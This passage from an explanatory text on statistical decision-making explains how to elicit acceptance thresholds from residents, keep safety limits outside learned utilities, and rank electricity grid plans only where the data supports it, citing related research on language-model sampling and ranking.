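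The safety ratings are also opinions. The study didn't follow any patients, and clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about several other criteria. The study's most useful lesson for the grid is to collect separate ratings of the properties that matter alongside the comparisons. Without those ratings, nobody could have examined the difference between preference and safety.

### From ranking to verdict

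Since comparisons leave the zero of the utility scale open, they can't show where "safe enough" begins. Suppose three residents all give the rural plan a utility of 0.33 and the cheap plan −0.33, with noise λ = 0.5, but have different thresholds c for what they would accept. If the chance of accepting a plan is

P(accept y) = Φ( (h(y) − c) / λ )

then their answers look like this:

| Threshold c | Chooses rural over cheap | Accepts the rural plan | Accepts the cheap plan |
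|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | Over 99% | 91% |
| 0 | 82% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 82% | 9% | Under 1% |

The first resident would accept either plan and the third would reject both, but no number of comparisons could tell them apart. Asking them to accept or reject individual plans would distinguish them quickly. If the utilities are already known and the plans are close to the threshold, ten such answers estimate c with a standard error of about 0.2.

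Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to language models. A common way to improve a model's output is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest learned score, but this may only find the least bad of a bad set. Rho and Lee let the judge reject every response. They fix the utility of rejecting at zero, so the chance of choosing response i from a set is

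P(i) = exp(hᵢ) / (1 + exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + …)

A positive utility now means that the judge is more likely to choose the response than to reject the whole set. In experiments on film-review sentiment, the standard method let through more than twice as many unacceptable responses when the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Using the new score as a safeguard cut these failures by 70%. A search through thousands of grid plans carries a similar risk, because the plan with the highest estimated utility is often one that the model overrates.

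Rejections are easy to mishandle. Rho and Lee mention a well-known dataset whose creators let people mark both responses as invalid, then removed those cases before training. Evaluators may also discard some rejections so that acceptances and rejections are equally common. If residents reject 80% of plans and evaluators discard rejections until they make up half of the data, a plan that residents would accept 20% of the time will appear to have a 50% chance of acceptance.

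A reference outcome is another way to set the zero. Evaluators can include the present grid in the comparisons and report the probability that a resident values each new plan more highly. This differs from the probability that the resident would choose the plan, because choices are noisy. Suppose the rural plan in the earlier one-comparison example had been compared with the present grid. After one choice, there is an 80% probability that the resident values the rural plan more, but only a 73% probability that they would choose it again. But if the present grid already leaves some districts with dangerous outages, a plan can easily beat it and still be unacceptable.

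Even a clear acceptance from every resident wouldn't make a plan safe. Residents can judge whether they would tolerate an outage, but not whether a transformer will overheat. Where engineers or the law have set a limit on a metric, evaluators should keep it outside the utility and consider only plans that meet it:

choose the plan with the highest expected h(y), provided that P(y breaks a limit) ≤ 1%

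When risk is counted as part of a utility, a large enough benefit can make up for it. The earlier plan with a 16% chance of breaking the voltage limit had an expected utility of −0.32, and extra rural service worth 0.5 would raise it to 0.18. With a separate limit on risk, the plan would fail however much rural service it added, because its predicted voltage is only one standard deviation above the legal minimum and would have to be 2.3. This calculation relies on the metrics model's error bars, so evaluators should still simulate every plan on the shortlist.

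The 1% threshold also needs a justification. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement can lead to a bad decision if the threshold doesn't suit the consequences of a mistake. They recommend that, before making the decision, stakeholders agree on how much risk they will accept and demand stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. Setting the threshold early also prevents the company responsible for the grid from adjusting the threshold until its preferred plan passes.

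Among the plans that pass, evaluators should rank only those that the data can separate. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) do this for chatbots in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They calculate confidence intervals for the differences between models' utilities and rank one model above another only if the interval excludes zero. The result is often a partial order, in which some models aren't ranked relative to each other. Using about 55,000 human comparisons, they found that many apparent differences in rank weren't statistically significant and that the order changed with prompt length.

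A GP's error bars on differences in utility serve the same purpose and give the probability that one plan is better than another. If the resident chooses the rural plan over the cheap one every time, that probability is 80% after one answer, 92% after two and 96% after three. An evaluator who requires 95% would leave the two plans unranked until the third answer.

A shortlist of 50 plans contains 1,225 pairs, so applying a 95% standard to each pair separately could allow about 61 false rankings. Evaluators can instead draw a thousand complete sets of utilities from the posterior and publish only a list of rankings that are all true at once in at least 950 of them. This list will be shorter, and evaluators will need some basis other than the learned utility to choose between plans it leaves unranked.
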